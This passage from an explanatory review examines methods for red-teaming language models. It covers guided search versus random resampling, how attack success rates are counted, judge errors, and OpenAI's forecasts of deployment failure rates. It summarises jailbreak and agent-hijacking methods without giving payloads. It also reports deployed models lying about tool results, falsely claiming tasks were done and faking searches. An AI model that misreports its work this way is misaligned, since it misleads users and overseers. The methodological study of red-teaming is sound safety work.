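Reported figures can easily omit the cost of building a search, as they do in the early comparison by Perez and colleagues. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The baseline was half a million questions sampled at random from Gopher itself, which was prompted for a list of questions to ask someone. The questions were not meant to match what users ask. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

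Three other methods built on those results. Few-shot generation added five of the earlier questions to the prompt as examples, favouring ones that had drawn offensive replies. This raised the failure rate and kept the questions about as varied. Supervised learning trained the attacker on the successful questions and had a similar failure rate but less variety. Reinforcement learning produced the repetitive attacker described earlier, which succeeded over 40% of the time.

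These percentages don't compare the methods using the same number of chatbot queries. All three methods started from the chatbot's replies to the half-million ordinary questions, and reinforcement learning needed further replies throughout training. That doesn't make the 40% wrong, but a tester with only a few thousand queries could not have reached it this way.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, set an explicit limit of 20,000 queries to the target, an older chatbot called BlenderBot-3B. They began with a large pool of possible user messages. Their method tests some at random, then fits a statistical model that predicts how offensive the reply to each untested message will be and how uncertain that prediction is. It chooses the next messages by expected improvement,

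E[max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)],

where f(x) is the unknown score of message x and f⁺ is a reference score based on the results so far. A message can therefore earn a test because the model expects it to cause a failure or because the model is very unsure about it. The score also includes a penalty for messages that resemble failures already found. A second version of the method can replace words in the messages, which lets it test messages outside the pool.

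Random sampling drew messages from the same pool. Lee and colleagues also tried simply sending the 20,000 most offensive messages, chosen without using the chatbot's replies. The table shows the percentage of queries that drew an offensive reply.

| Message pool | Random | Simple ranking | Bayesian search | Bayesian search with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model Bloom | 0.8 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 39.1 |
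| ConvAI2 conversations | 1.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 44.0 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 2.8 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 41.3 |
| Written by the model OPT-66B | 4.2 | 41.5 | 11.4 | 70.8 |
| Written by people to provoke a chatbot | 25.2 | 57.2 | 50.2 | 65.2 |

Bayesian search found more failures than random sampling on every pool. Its advantage ranged from twice as many failures on the provocative messages to about 13 times as many on the pool where random sampling found the fewest. Part of this variation is arithmetic, because no method can do more than four times as well as a baseline that already succeeds a quarter of the time.

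The simple ranking matched or beat the basic Bayesian search on three of the five pools. Much of the gain over random sampling therefore came from something testers already knew, that rude messages tend to get rude replies. When Lee and colleagues gave the Bayesian search the same offensiveness scores, it matched the ranking on ConvAI2, did only slightly better on the provocative messages, and did clearly better on the other three pools. Removing all offensive messages from the Bloom pool made the test harder. Random sampling then succeeded 0.6% of the time, the ranking 3.1%, the search with offensiveness scores 6.4%, and the version that also edited messages 15.6%.

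These methods all sent the same number of queries to the chatbot, but they used different amounts of computation. The ranking scored every message in the pool, and the Bayesian search repeatedly refitted its statistical model. This difference matters little if running the target takes much more computation than the scoring.

Lee and colleagues also tested two of Perez's methods, few-shot generation and supervised learning, and gave both methods the chatbot's replies to the entire pool first. For the Bloom pool, this took a million extra queries. The supervised method then caused failures in 12% of its 20,000 tests, or about 2,400. At the random rate, the million extra queries would already have found about 8,000 failures, so a tester who only wanted a large number of failures could have stopped there.

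### Sending the same prompt again

Another random baseline sends the same prompt repeatedly and samples different replies. Chouldechova and colleagues used it to check a comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods. They sent each of the comparison's 160 supposedly harmful prompts 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0, which makes replies unusually random. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. In the original comparison, which gave attacks about the same number of tries, the best method reached 88% on this model and most of the others were below 60%.

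If every prompt had a 3.5% chance of working each time, about 83% of them would work at least once in 50 tries. Much of an elaborate attack's apparent success may therefore come from the number of tries it gets, and how researchers count those tries can greatly change a success rate.

The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% only roughly measures what the attack added, although Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most replies. The prompts also made it easier for the baseline to succeed. Some were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and in the original comparison 31% of the prompts had succeeded with a single plain try. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how well resampling works on current models.

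This baseline also differs from random sampling of inputs because a person had already chosen the 160 requests. Resampling only tests whether the model will eventually comply with them, so it would never find region S unless somebody had thought to ask a question in S. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a stronger baseline, Best-of-N, which randomly changes the prompt before each try but also starts from a request that a person has chosen.

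Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured how much computation both approaches used. They ran five published attacks on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. One step of prompt optimisation took as much computation as generating 35 to 392 extra replies, depending on the attack. Most existing attacks used nearly all their computation on optimisation and then generated a single reply. Shifting some of it to generating repeated replies raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation.

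They also checked whether each attack's prompts improved by comparing those from later steps with the first one, taking 50 replies to each prompt. Only GCG, a gradient method, improved its prompts consistently. An attack that uses a second language model to rewrite prompts did so to a lesser extent. The other methods benefited mostly from additional tries.

Their results for Llama 3.1 8B allow a rough comparison of compute. One GCG step used about as much compute as generating 92 replies, so the totals below count each step as 92 replies.

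| Method | Approximate cost, in replies | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, 50 replies | 50 | 46% |
| Plain request, 1,000 replies | 1,000 | 65% |
| 5 steps with the usual objective, then 50 replies | 510 | 46% |
| 5 steps with a new objective, then 50 replies | 510 | 64% |
| 250 steps with the new objective, then 50 replies | 23,050 | 84% |

Five steps with the usual objective took ten times as much computation as plain resampling and brought no improvement. With the new objective, which Beyer and colleagues designed for use with repeated replies, five steps did about as well as 1,000 plain replies with half the computation. Guidance reached 84%, but with about 23 times as much computation as the largest run of plain resampling. Resampling might have closed some of the gap with that much computation. Raising the temperature would not have helped, since success on this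 model peaked near 1.0 and fell sharply above that as the replies became incoherent.

Long optimisation seems more worthwhile against models that resist more strongly, though not in every case. One of the four targets was a version of Llama 2 with extra training to return to a refusal even after it has begun to comply. Against this model, five steps of GCG with the usual objective, followed by 50 replies, succeeded on 4% of requests, while 250 steps succeeded on 52%. On a Llama 3 model with a different defence, 250 steps succeeded on only 11%.

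### A replication in simulated driving

One apparent win for guidance came from a difference in how the software counted collisions in a driving simulator, even though collisions should be easier to count than harmful replies. In 2023, Haq and colleagues reported that a reinforcement-learning tester called MORLOT found more safety violations in an automated car than random testing did. In 2024, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, with 20 runs per method on each of three routes.

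At each step, MORLOT chose one of 17 small changes to the car ahead, a pedestrian or the weather. The random tester chose from the same list without learning from the results. Both had four hours per run, which for MORLOT included the time spent learning.

Giamattei and colleagues found that a setting in the original code had initially been undocumented. By default, the software counted a collision in the random runs only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero. The simulator's sensors often registered a collision while that distance was still slightly above zero, and the software counted those collisions for MORLOT but not for the random tester. The table shows the average number of violations per run.

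| Route | MORLOT | Random, sensors counted | Random, default setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Once the software counted collisions the same way for both methods, their results did not differ significantly. The change in counting multiplied the random tester's score by about three to five.

Giamattei and colleagues also worked out why MORLOT hadn't learned anything useful. It kept a table of situations and the actions that had worked in them, but it described each situation with exact decimal numbers, so the same one almost never came up twice. And once it had broken the easy safety requirements, it spent the rest of its time on one that was nearly impossible to break, because coming close still earned a high score.

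They then built a tester that used a neural network to recognise similar situations and focused on collisions with the car ahead. It caused about twice as many of these collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but significantly fewer on the left turn. The score rewarded it for bringing the two cars closer together. On the right turn, the manoeuvre it learned for this also led to crashes, but on the left turn it seldom did. The random tester mostly let the car ahead keep going straight, which on the left-turn route took it into an obstacle and left it blocking the road.

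The new tester chose many of its actions at random for about the first 50 minutes and did no better than the random tester during that time. If the tests had run for one hour instead of four, the comparison would probably have shown little benefit from guidance on any route.

### Newer models

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent comparison in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*. They ran more than a million tests on five systems, including plain chat models, in-car navigation assistants and assistants that control a car's functions. The underlying models included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each method had two hours per run, enough for about 900 tests.

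A language model wrote each test message from a list of features, such as the topic, how polite the user is and whether the message contains typos. The random baseline chose feature combinations at random, without trying to match how often users send such messages. The guided methods used evolutionary search, which combines and alters the lists that scored best. A third approach, combinatorial testing, tried to cover the possible combinations of any four features.

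Guided search found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial testing in nearly all of the 18 configurations. The guided methods' extra computation counted toward the time limit, so this result is stronger than one based only on equal numbers of queries.

The best kind of guidance depended on the aim. The original method, *STELLAR* (2026), was designed only to maximize the number of failures, and it found the most. Newer versions that also rewarded messages for differing from earlier failures found fewer, but covered more types of failure on all five systems. Sorokin and colleagues measured variety on equal-sized samples of failures, so a method couldn't score higher just by finding more failures.

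Some of guided search's lead over random testing may come from judge errors. In the chat-model tests, GPT-4o-mini scored replies during the search and also decided afterwards which ones were failures. A search that favours messages with bad scores will also favour those whose replies the judge wrongly scores as bad, which random sampling does not do. Sorokin and colleagues tested judges on 1,000 existing question-and-answer pairs, but the error rate could be higher on replies that a search has selected. A fairer check would have people label equal samples of the failures from each method.

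*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar advantage on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. With the same evaluation budget, its guided method found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, compared with 23 for an earlier automated attacker, 18 for fixed templates and 12 for human experts. It also had a higher discovery rate than a random baseline. These small counts from a single model are weak evidence of how large the advantage would be elsewhere.

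*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), from Microsoft, searches for whole attack strategies. A coding agent repeatedly edits a program that generates attacks, runs it, and reads which attacks worked. On models that the agent hadn't used during development, the program's attacks succeeded at a rate on average 17 percentage points above the strongest of seven existing collections of jailbreak prompts. On frontier models where those collections rarely worked, the gain was up to 16 points. But this compares adaptive attacks with fixed ones that people had already designed, so it doesn't show how random sampling would have done with the same budget.

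Current models have fewer easy failures than the chatbots of 2022, which should make guidance more valuable. These studies are consistent with that but don't establish it, because they used different targets, judges and baselines. Similar gains in percentage points can also be very different in relative terms. A rise from 4% to 20% multiplies the number of successes by five, while a rise from 60% to 77% increases it by less than a third. To measure the trend, researchers would have to run the same attacker and random baseline on several generations of models, with equal budgets.

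Guided search's advantage over random sampling won't necessarily keep growing as failures become rarer. Lee and colleagues' search worked well on a pool where about one random message in 125 caused a failure, so a few hundred random tests were usually enough to find a first failure to guide the search. If only one message in a million caused a failure, 20,000 random queries would have about a 2% chance of finding any, and guided search would do no better without near-misses to score.

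## What does an attack success rate measure?

Many of the comparisons above scored methods by attack success rate, and red-teaming reports often use it to describe how vulnerable a model is. Two studies can both report 60% but measure different things. A team can raise the rate for the same model by allowing more attempts, using a judge that counts more failed attacks as successes, or reporting only its best prompt.

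### What the rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in a drug trial. If 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the standard one, doctors care because these figures estimate how future patients will do. The two figures are comparable only if they cover the same period. Red-teaming studies often do the equivalent of comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other.

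An attack success rate is also an estimate of a probability, and testers have to specify which one. Chouldechova and colleagues call this specification a probabilistic threat model. It contains a goal distribution (which harmful requests attackers make, and how often), success criteria that define which replies count, and conditions such as the attacker's access and number of attempts. In a test, a list of prompts stands in for the goal distribution and a judge for the success criteria. Because the goals are an attacker's, even a perfectly measured rate is not the failure frequency in ordinary use.

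Test prompts can be poor substitutes for the goals they are meant to represent. The comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods described in the previous section concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially easy to break on political requests, where attacks succeeded over 80% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political prompts against OpenAI's usage policy and found one that the model would clearly violate the policy by answering and two that it clearly could answer without a violation. The other seven were borderline, often because they only asked whether the model *could* do something. A high success rate on such prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

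Attack success rates are also hard to compare across kinds of harm, because the prompts for one kind may be easier. The comparison would be meaningful if both sets of prompts came from real users' requests, since the rates would then describe how often the model complies with each kind of request in actual use.

### Counting attempts

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines attack success rate as the share of all inputs sent that succeed. In most jailbreaking studies, it is the share of *goals* achieved, and one success in many attempts may be enough for a goal to count. If a tester tries each of 100 goals 50 times and achieves half of them exactly once, the success rate is 1% of attempts or 50% of goals.

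In a competition hosted by the company Gray Swan, over 400 people tried to hijack AI agents by planting malicious instructions in material the agents would read. They succeeded at least once against all 13 models, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* by CAISI, a centre for AI testing and standards within NIST. But Dziemian (2026) notes that the published success rates are calculated from all of the more than 272,000 attempts. A participant who makes a hundred careless attempts before a successful one therefore lowers a model's rate, even though the model is no safer.

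The label "Top-1" has two meanings. Some researchers count a goal as achieved if at least one of several attacks works on it. Others calculate a separate rate for each attack and report the highest. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the goals, the first method gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat: GCG, a gradient attack, and Generation Exploitation, which leaves the prompt alone and samples replies under many different settings. Generation Exploitation had an attack success rate of 0.89, and GCG had one of 0.31. But for each goal, Generation Exploitation generated eight replies under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. This has nearly the same effect as counting a success if any of the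 392 replies succeeds. GCG improved its prompt over 500 steps and then generated a single reply.

If each reply has a 1% chance of achieving a goal, there is a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 replies. A method with 392 tries can therefore score close to 100% on goals where a method with one try would score 1%. The result doesn't establish which attack is better. A fairer test would also have counted a success for GCG if any of 392 prompts from its search had worked.

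Huang and colleagues concluded that some sampling settings made models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment, generating 49 replies to each of 100 prompts under every setting. On the 13B model, the chance that a single reply succeeded stayed near 0.2 across most settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature.

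Both can happen because a higher temperature spreads the successes over more prompts. If 20 prompts in 100 always succeed and the other 80 never do, the success rate is 20% whether each prompt gets one try or 49. If every prompt instead succeeds 20% of the time, the one-try rate is still 20%, but nearly every prompt will succeed at least once in 49 tries. The real change was less extreme. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a slight one. The pattern isn't universal, since the one-try rate rose more clearly with temperature on the smaller 7B model. This sensitivity to repeated tries is also why plain resampling was such a strong baseline in the previous section.

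An experiment in CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* also suggests that success chances vary widely. Testers tried to make an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks. Making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would have raised the rate to almost 100%, so some attacks must have had a much lower chance than others.

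The number of attempts can also reverse a ranking. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The one that was behind after a single attempt was ahead after 15. They model the goals' success probabilities with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, this gives

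rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − rate after n attempts) · (n/N)^α,

where n is the number of attempts already made and α depends on how many goals have success probabilities close to zero. The more such goals there are, the smaller α is and the more slowly the rate rises. If α is 0.4 and 60% of goals succeed within 100 attempts, about 84% should succeed within 1,000.

Using 100 attempts per goal, Feng and colleagues predicted the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. The prediction holds only for the goals and the attack that produced the data. It is also a prediction of what the judge will flag, so it includes the judge's mistakes.

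### Errors by the judge

Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Real failures make up a fraction a of all replies, and the judge flags TPR · a of them. Harmless replies make up the remaining 1 − a, and the judge flags FPR · (1 − a) of those. So, on average,

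reported rate = TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a).

Suppose the judge catches 95% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies.

| True rate | Reported rate | Share of flagged replies that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 99% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 49% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.9% |

This judge is accurate enough for a model that fails half the time, but for a model that fails once in 10,000 replies, the measured failure rate is about 100 times too high. If developers made that model fail a tenth as often, the measured rate would hardly change, because nearly all the failures counted are false alarms.

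Real judges can be much less accurate than this one. *ATTCK-R*, a 2026 jailbreaking paper, reports that its judge wrongly flagged 15 of the 157 replies that human labelers considered harmless, or nearly 10%, and missed 18 of the 122 they considered harmful. With those error rates, the reported attack success rate is correct only when the true rate is about 39%. It is too high for models with a lower true rate and too low for models with a higher one, so a true rate of 70% would appear as about 63%.

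Testers who know the judge's error rates can solve the equation for a:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the error rates from replies that people have also labelled, and giving a confidence interval with the corrected figure.

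The correction works well when failures are common, but when they are rare, testers need to know the judge's FPR very precisely. In the last row of the table, the reported rate is 1.01% and the FPR is 1%. If testers put the FPR at 0.99% instead, their corrected estimate doubles. If they put it at 1.01%, the estimate falls slightly below zero. To measure the FPR with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, they would have to label about a million harmless replies. Reading the hundred or so replies that the judge flags in every 10,000 takes far less work, although it won't reveal the failures that the judge missed.

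A weak judge makes the correction less stable at any failure rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a result that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/(TPR − FPR)². Halving the gap between the two rates therefore quadruples the variance.

A judge's error rates can also differ between models, even when its overall accuracy is the same on both. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models that each fail half the time and a judge that is right about 80% of each model's replies, yet the reported attack success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for example, the judge catches 76% of the first model's real failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless replies, but catches 90% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless replies.

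Switching judges can reverse which model looks safer. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack succeeded on 24% of goals with Claude Haiku and 40% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a judge based on fixed rules, but on 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge. A judge's error rates on one model's replies therefore can't safely be used to correct the attack success rate for another model.

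### How search finds the judge's mistakes

Guided search favours the judge's mistakes as well as real failures, which may explain part of its lead in Sorokin and colleagues' tests. Repeated sampling alone can also inflate the attack success rate. If a model never fails but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies at random, the chance of at least one "success" in 392 tries is again 98%, so the model's attack success rate could be almost 100%.

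An attacker that uses the judge's scores to choose its next attempt is even more likely to find such mistakes, because a prompt that confuses the judge scores as high as one that makes the model fail. Casper and colleagues' second attacker, described earlier, did this when it elicited replies that its classifier labelled false even though they made no factual claim.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judge verdicts with more than 6,000 human labels on replies from four open models under five attacks. The attacks included Best-of-N, which made up to 10,000 tries per request, and a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to improve its prompts. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after each attack's rate was multiplied by the share of its flagged replies that people also considered harmful. People also didn't consistently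 rate replies from later stages of optimisation as more harmful than those from earlier stages.

The title refers to the finding that four other judges agreed with people only slightly more often than a coin flip would. That figure overstates how unreliable judges usually are, because people labelled only the replies that an initial judge had flagged. That left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. But the flagged replies determine an attack's success rate, so the result is still a serious problem for red-teaming. Combining judges didn't solve it, because on some kinds of request they were almost unanimous and wrong.

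Beyer and colleagues found a smaller effect. Two people checked 400 replies that a judge had flagged. The judge was right about 59% of them when the model had given only one reply to each prompt, and 54% when the model had given many replies and the judge had flagged just one. Correcting for the judge's errors lowered success rates considerably in some cases, but repeated sampling still worked much better than taking a single reply, so these errors account for only part of its apparent benefit.

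*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply has a 54% chance of being a real failure, independently of the others, there is a 90% chance that at least one of three is real. The actual improvement may be smaller, because a judge that misclassifies one reply to a prompt may misclassify similar replies too.

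### Choosing the best prompt afterwards

Testers often try many prompts and report the success rate of the best one. That rate overstates how well the prompt works, even with a perfect judge. Suppose a team tries 1,000 prompts 20 times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 1%. The chance that a particular prompt succeeds three or more times is about 0.1%. Across 1,000 prompts, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. The team would then report a success rate of at least 15% for a prompt whose true rate is 1%.

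To correct the estimate, the team can run the chosen prompt again and count only the new results, because it picked the prompt for its luck in the original 20 tries. In 500 new tries, the prompt would succeed about five times, which gives the correct rate of 1%.

Giving each prompt more tries during the search also reduces the error. With the same 20,000 tests, the team could have tried 100 prompts 200 times each. The best prompt would most likely have succeeded six times, for an apparent rate of 3%.

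Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured this effect on exam questions rather than attacks. Software searched for instructions that would help 11 open models answer questions in mathematics and law. Scoring the best instructions on the same questions used to choose them gave results that averaged 1 to 3 percentage points above a reference score. Part of this gap arose because the rule behind the reference score chose among the shortlisted instructions partly at random, instead of always taking the best. The overstatement is much smaller than in the 1,000-prompt example, probably because each set of instructions faced many questions and correct answers were common, which left less room for luck than rare failures do.

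Fresh tries on the same goal show how well a prompt works on that goal. Measuring how well an attack works on other goals requires goals that weren't used to develop it. CAISI did something close to this by using some of an agent's legitimate tasks to develop attacks and others to test them. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. Choosing the strongest attack by its results on the test tasks would still introduce some selection error, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 70 points.

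### When a rate isn't needed

Red teams often want only to prove that a failure exists, which takes one confirmed example. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use from their criticism. The number of attempts doesn't matter, and neither does picking the most alarming reply out of thousands. The judge's errors still matter, but a person can read the one reply and decide whether it is a failure.

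A rate becomes necessary when someone claims that one model is safer than another, that a repair has worked or that a new attack beats an old one. For these claims, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers:

- define what they want to measure, including the goals, the success criteria and the attacker's conditions;
- compare only rates that estimate comparable quantities;
- check that complying with each test prompt really would count as a failure;
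- report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method, and correct the rates where the errors differ substantially.

CAISI adds that testers should give results for individual tasks as well as the average. Its five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, and an average gives success on each the same weight.

Testers should also keep a detailed record of every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often left the counting rule unclear and that the accompanying code often omitted the calculation. They had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

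## Do adversarially chosen prompts predict failures in deployment?

Testing a new model on prompts chosen to cause failures gives a failure rate far above the one users will see, but the result could still be useful for comparing models. If the new model fails on half as many of these prompts as the old one did, it may also fail half as often in use. In the most direct published test of this idea, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast the failure rates of new models from a random sample of real conversations and, separately, from a collection of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They then checked both forecasts against real traffic after release.

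The study's own method, deployment simulation, replays logged ChatGPT conversations, as described earlier, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A judge model labels the replies, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same judge labels the new model's real replies. The study therefore tests how well each method predicts the judge's count, including its mistakes.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as the model claiming to have finished a task when it hadn't. The researchers made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

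The rival method, Challenging Prompts, is a test OpenAI already used in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. It covers nine of the categories of disallowed content. Its prompts come from real users, but OpenAI selected them because earlier models had handled them badly. So the study doesn't show how well searching for prompts that make the new model fail would have predicted its failures.

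### How selecting old failures distorts a test

OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) that error rates on Challenging Prompts don't represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 6.7% of the test prompts about sexual content and 16.9% of those about violence. In real traffic, the rates were 110.2 and 13.7 per 100,000 replies. The test rate was therefore about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times the real rate for violence. Because these ratios differ by a factor of 20, testers can't estimate real rates by dividing test rates by a single constant.

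Testing models on prompts selected because an earlier model failed on them can also give a false picture of progress. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on 10 of every 100,000 prompts that users send, but on different prompts. If testers build a test from the old model's failures, the old model will fail on most of the test prompts and the new one on very few. The new model will look much safer, although users will encounter failures just as often.

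The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. OpenAI says the older models' lower scores were expected, because attacker models had written the prompts to break earlier models. Astra also did better against attackers that adapt to its replies, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain all of its lead.

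### Predicting the direction of change

In 13 cases, the rate of one type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism. None of the four models failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the results didn't indicate whether the failure rate would rise or fall, and the researchers counted that as wrong. Over the same period, the rate of extremist content in real traffic went from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, then to 0.8, and then to 4.6. A test on which every model gets a perfect score can't detect such changes. In the ten cases where the test did indicate a direction, it was right seven times and the simulation nine times, a small difference.

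Two of the other misses involved help with violent crime, where the rate in real traffic fell but the test results got worse. The last involved sexual content, where both methods had predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance. These errors matter less for safety, since some of these rates barely changed.

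### Predicting the rates

A Challenging Prompts score is not a forecast of the rate in real traffic, so Williams and colleagues had to convert it into one. For each kind of failure, they fitted

log(rate in traffic) = α · log(test failure rate) + β

to the results for the three earlier models, and used the fitted line to forecast GPT-5.4. This corrects for a constant exaggeration, but it estimates two unknowns from only three points.

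They also compared the simulation with a no-change forecast, which reuses the previous model's rate. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of failure | Actual rate | Simulation | No change | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
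| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | not covered |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | not covered |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | not covered |

The simulation had lower error than Challenging Prompts on six of the nine kinds of failure that both covered (p = 0.047). About three quarters of its overall advantage came from sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the test prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line forecast a rate far below the actual one.

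The p-value is weaker evidence than it looks. It was 0.13 with the forecasts the researchers registered before release. Before looking at the outcomes, they made the simulation more realistic, and the p-value fell to 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts, which raised the p-value to 0.047. They write that this final result "should not be described as confirmatory".

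The study found no evidence that simulation predicts failure rates better than a forecast of no change (p = 0.66). Simulation had a lower error on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average error was no lower. Its error was lower on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Developers don't know in advance how much each rate will change, so they can't choose the better method for each one.

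However, a forecast of no change misses every increase. Lying about tools (misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result) became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly.

The simulation's worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation underestimated the rate 21-fold. It predicted that the rate would fall to about a sixth of its previous level, but the rate more than tripled.

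Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of failure are over 100 times as common as others, so any forecast that gets this broad pattern right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of roughly 0.87 both for the simulation and for a forecast that rates would not change. The typical error is more informative than the correlation. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

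OpenAI also published some of its forecasts when it released GPT-5.4. In the system card, it estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy and about 47 per 100,000 would violate it. It expected fewer violations in practice, because ChatGPT has safeguards besides the model's own training. The later study measured 63.4 violations per 100,000 replies.

### Where the simulation went wrong

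A forecast can miss because users send different messages to the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real deployment. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by also simulating GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Any difference between the rate in that simulation and the real rate must come from the conditions. They measured the effect of different messages by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rates on its own conversations and on those of GPT-5.2.

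Most of the largest errors came from failing to reproduce the conditions of deployment exactly. Had the researchers reproduced them perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging for representative testing, since developers can fix their software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But these models came out only months apart and did broadly similar things. A model with very different abilities might change users' requests much more.

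Failure rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use. For the typical kind of failure, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Sampling only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts, although some of the variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a judge a real and a simulated session and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time. The error rate rose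 to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and a read-only network connection.

### When a model recognises a test

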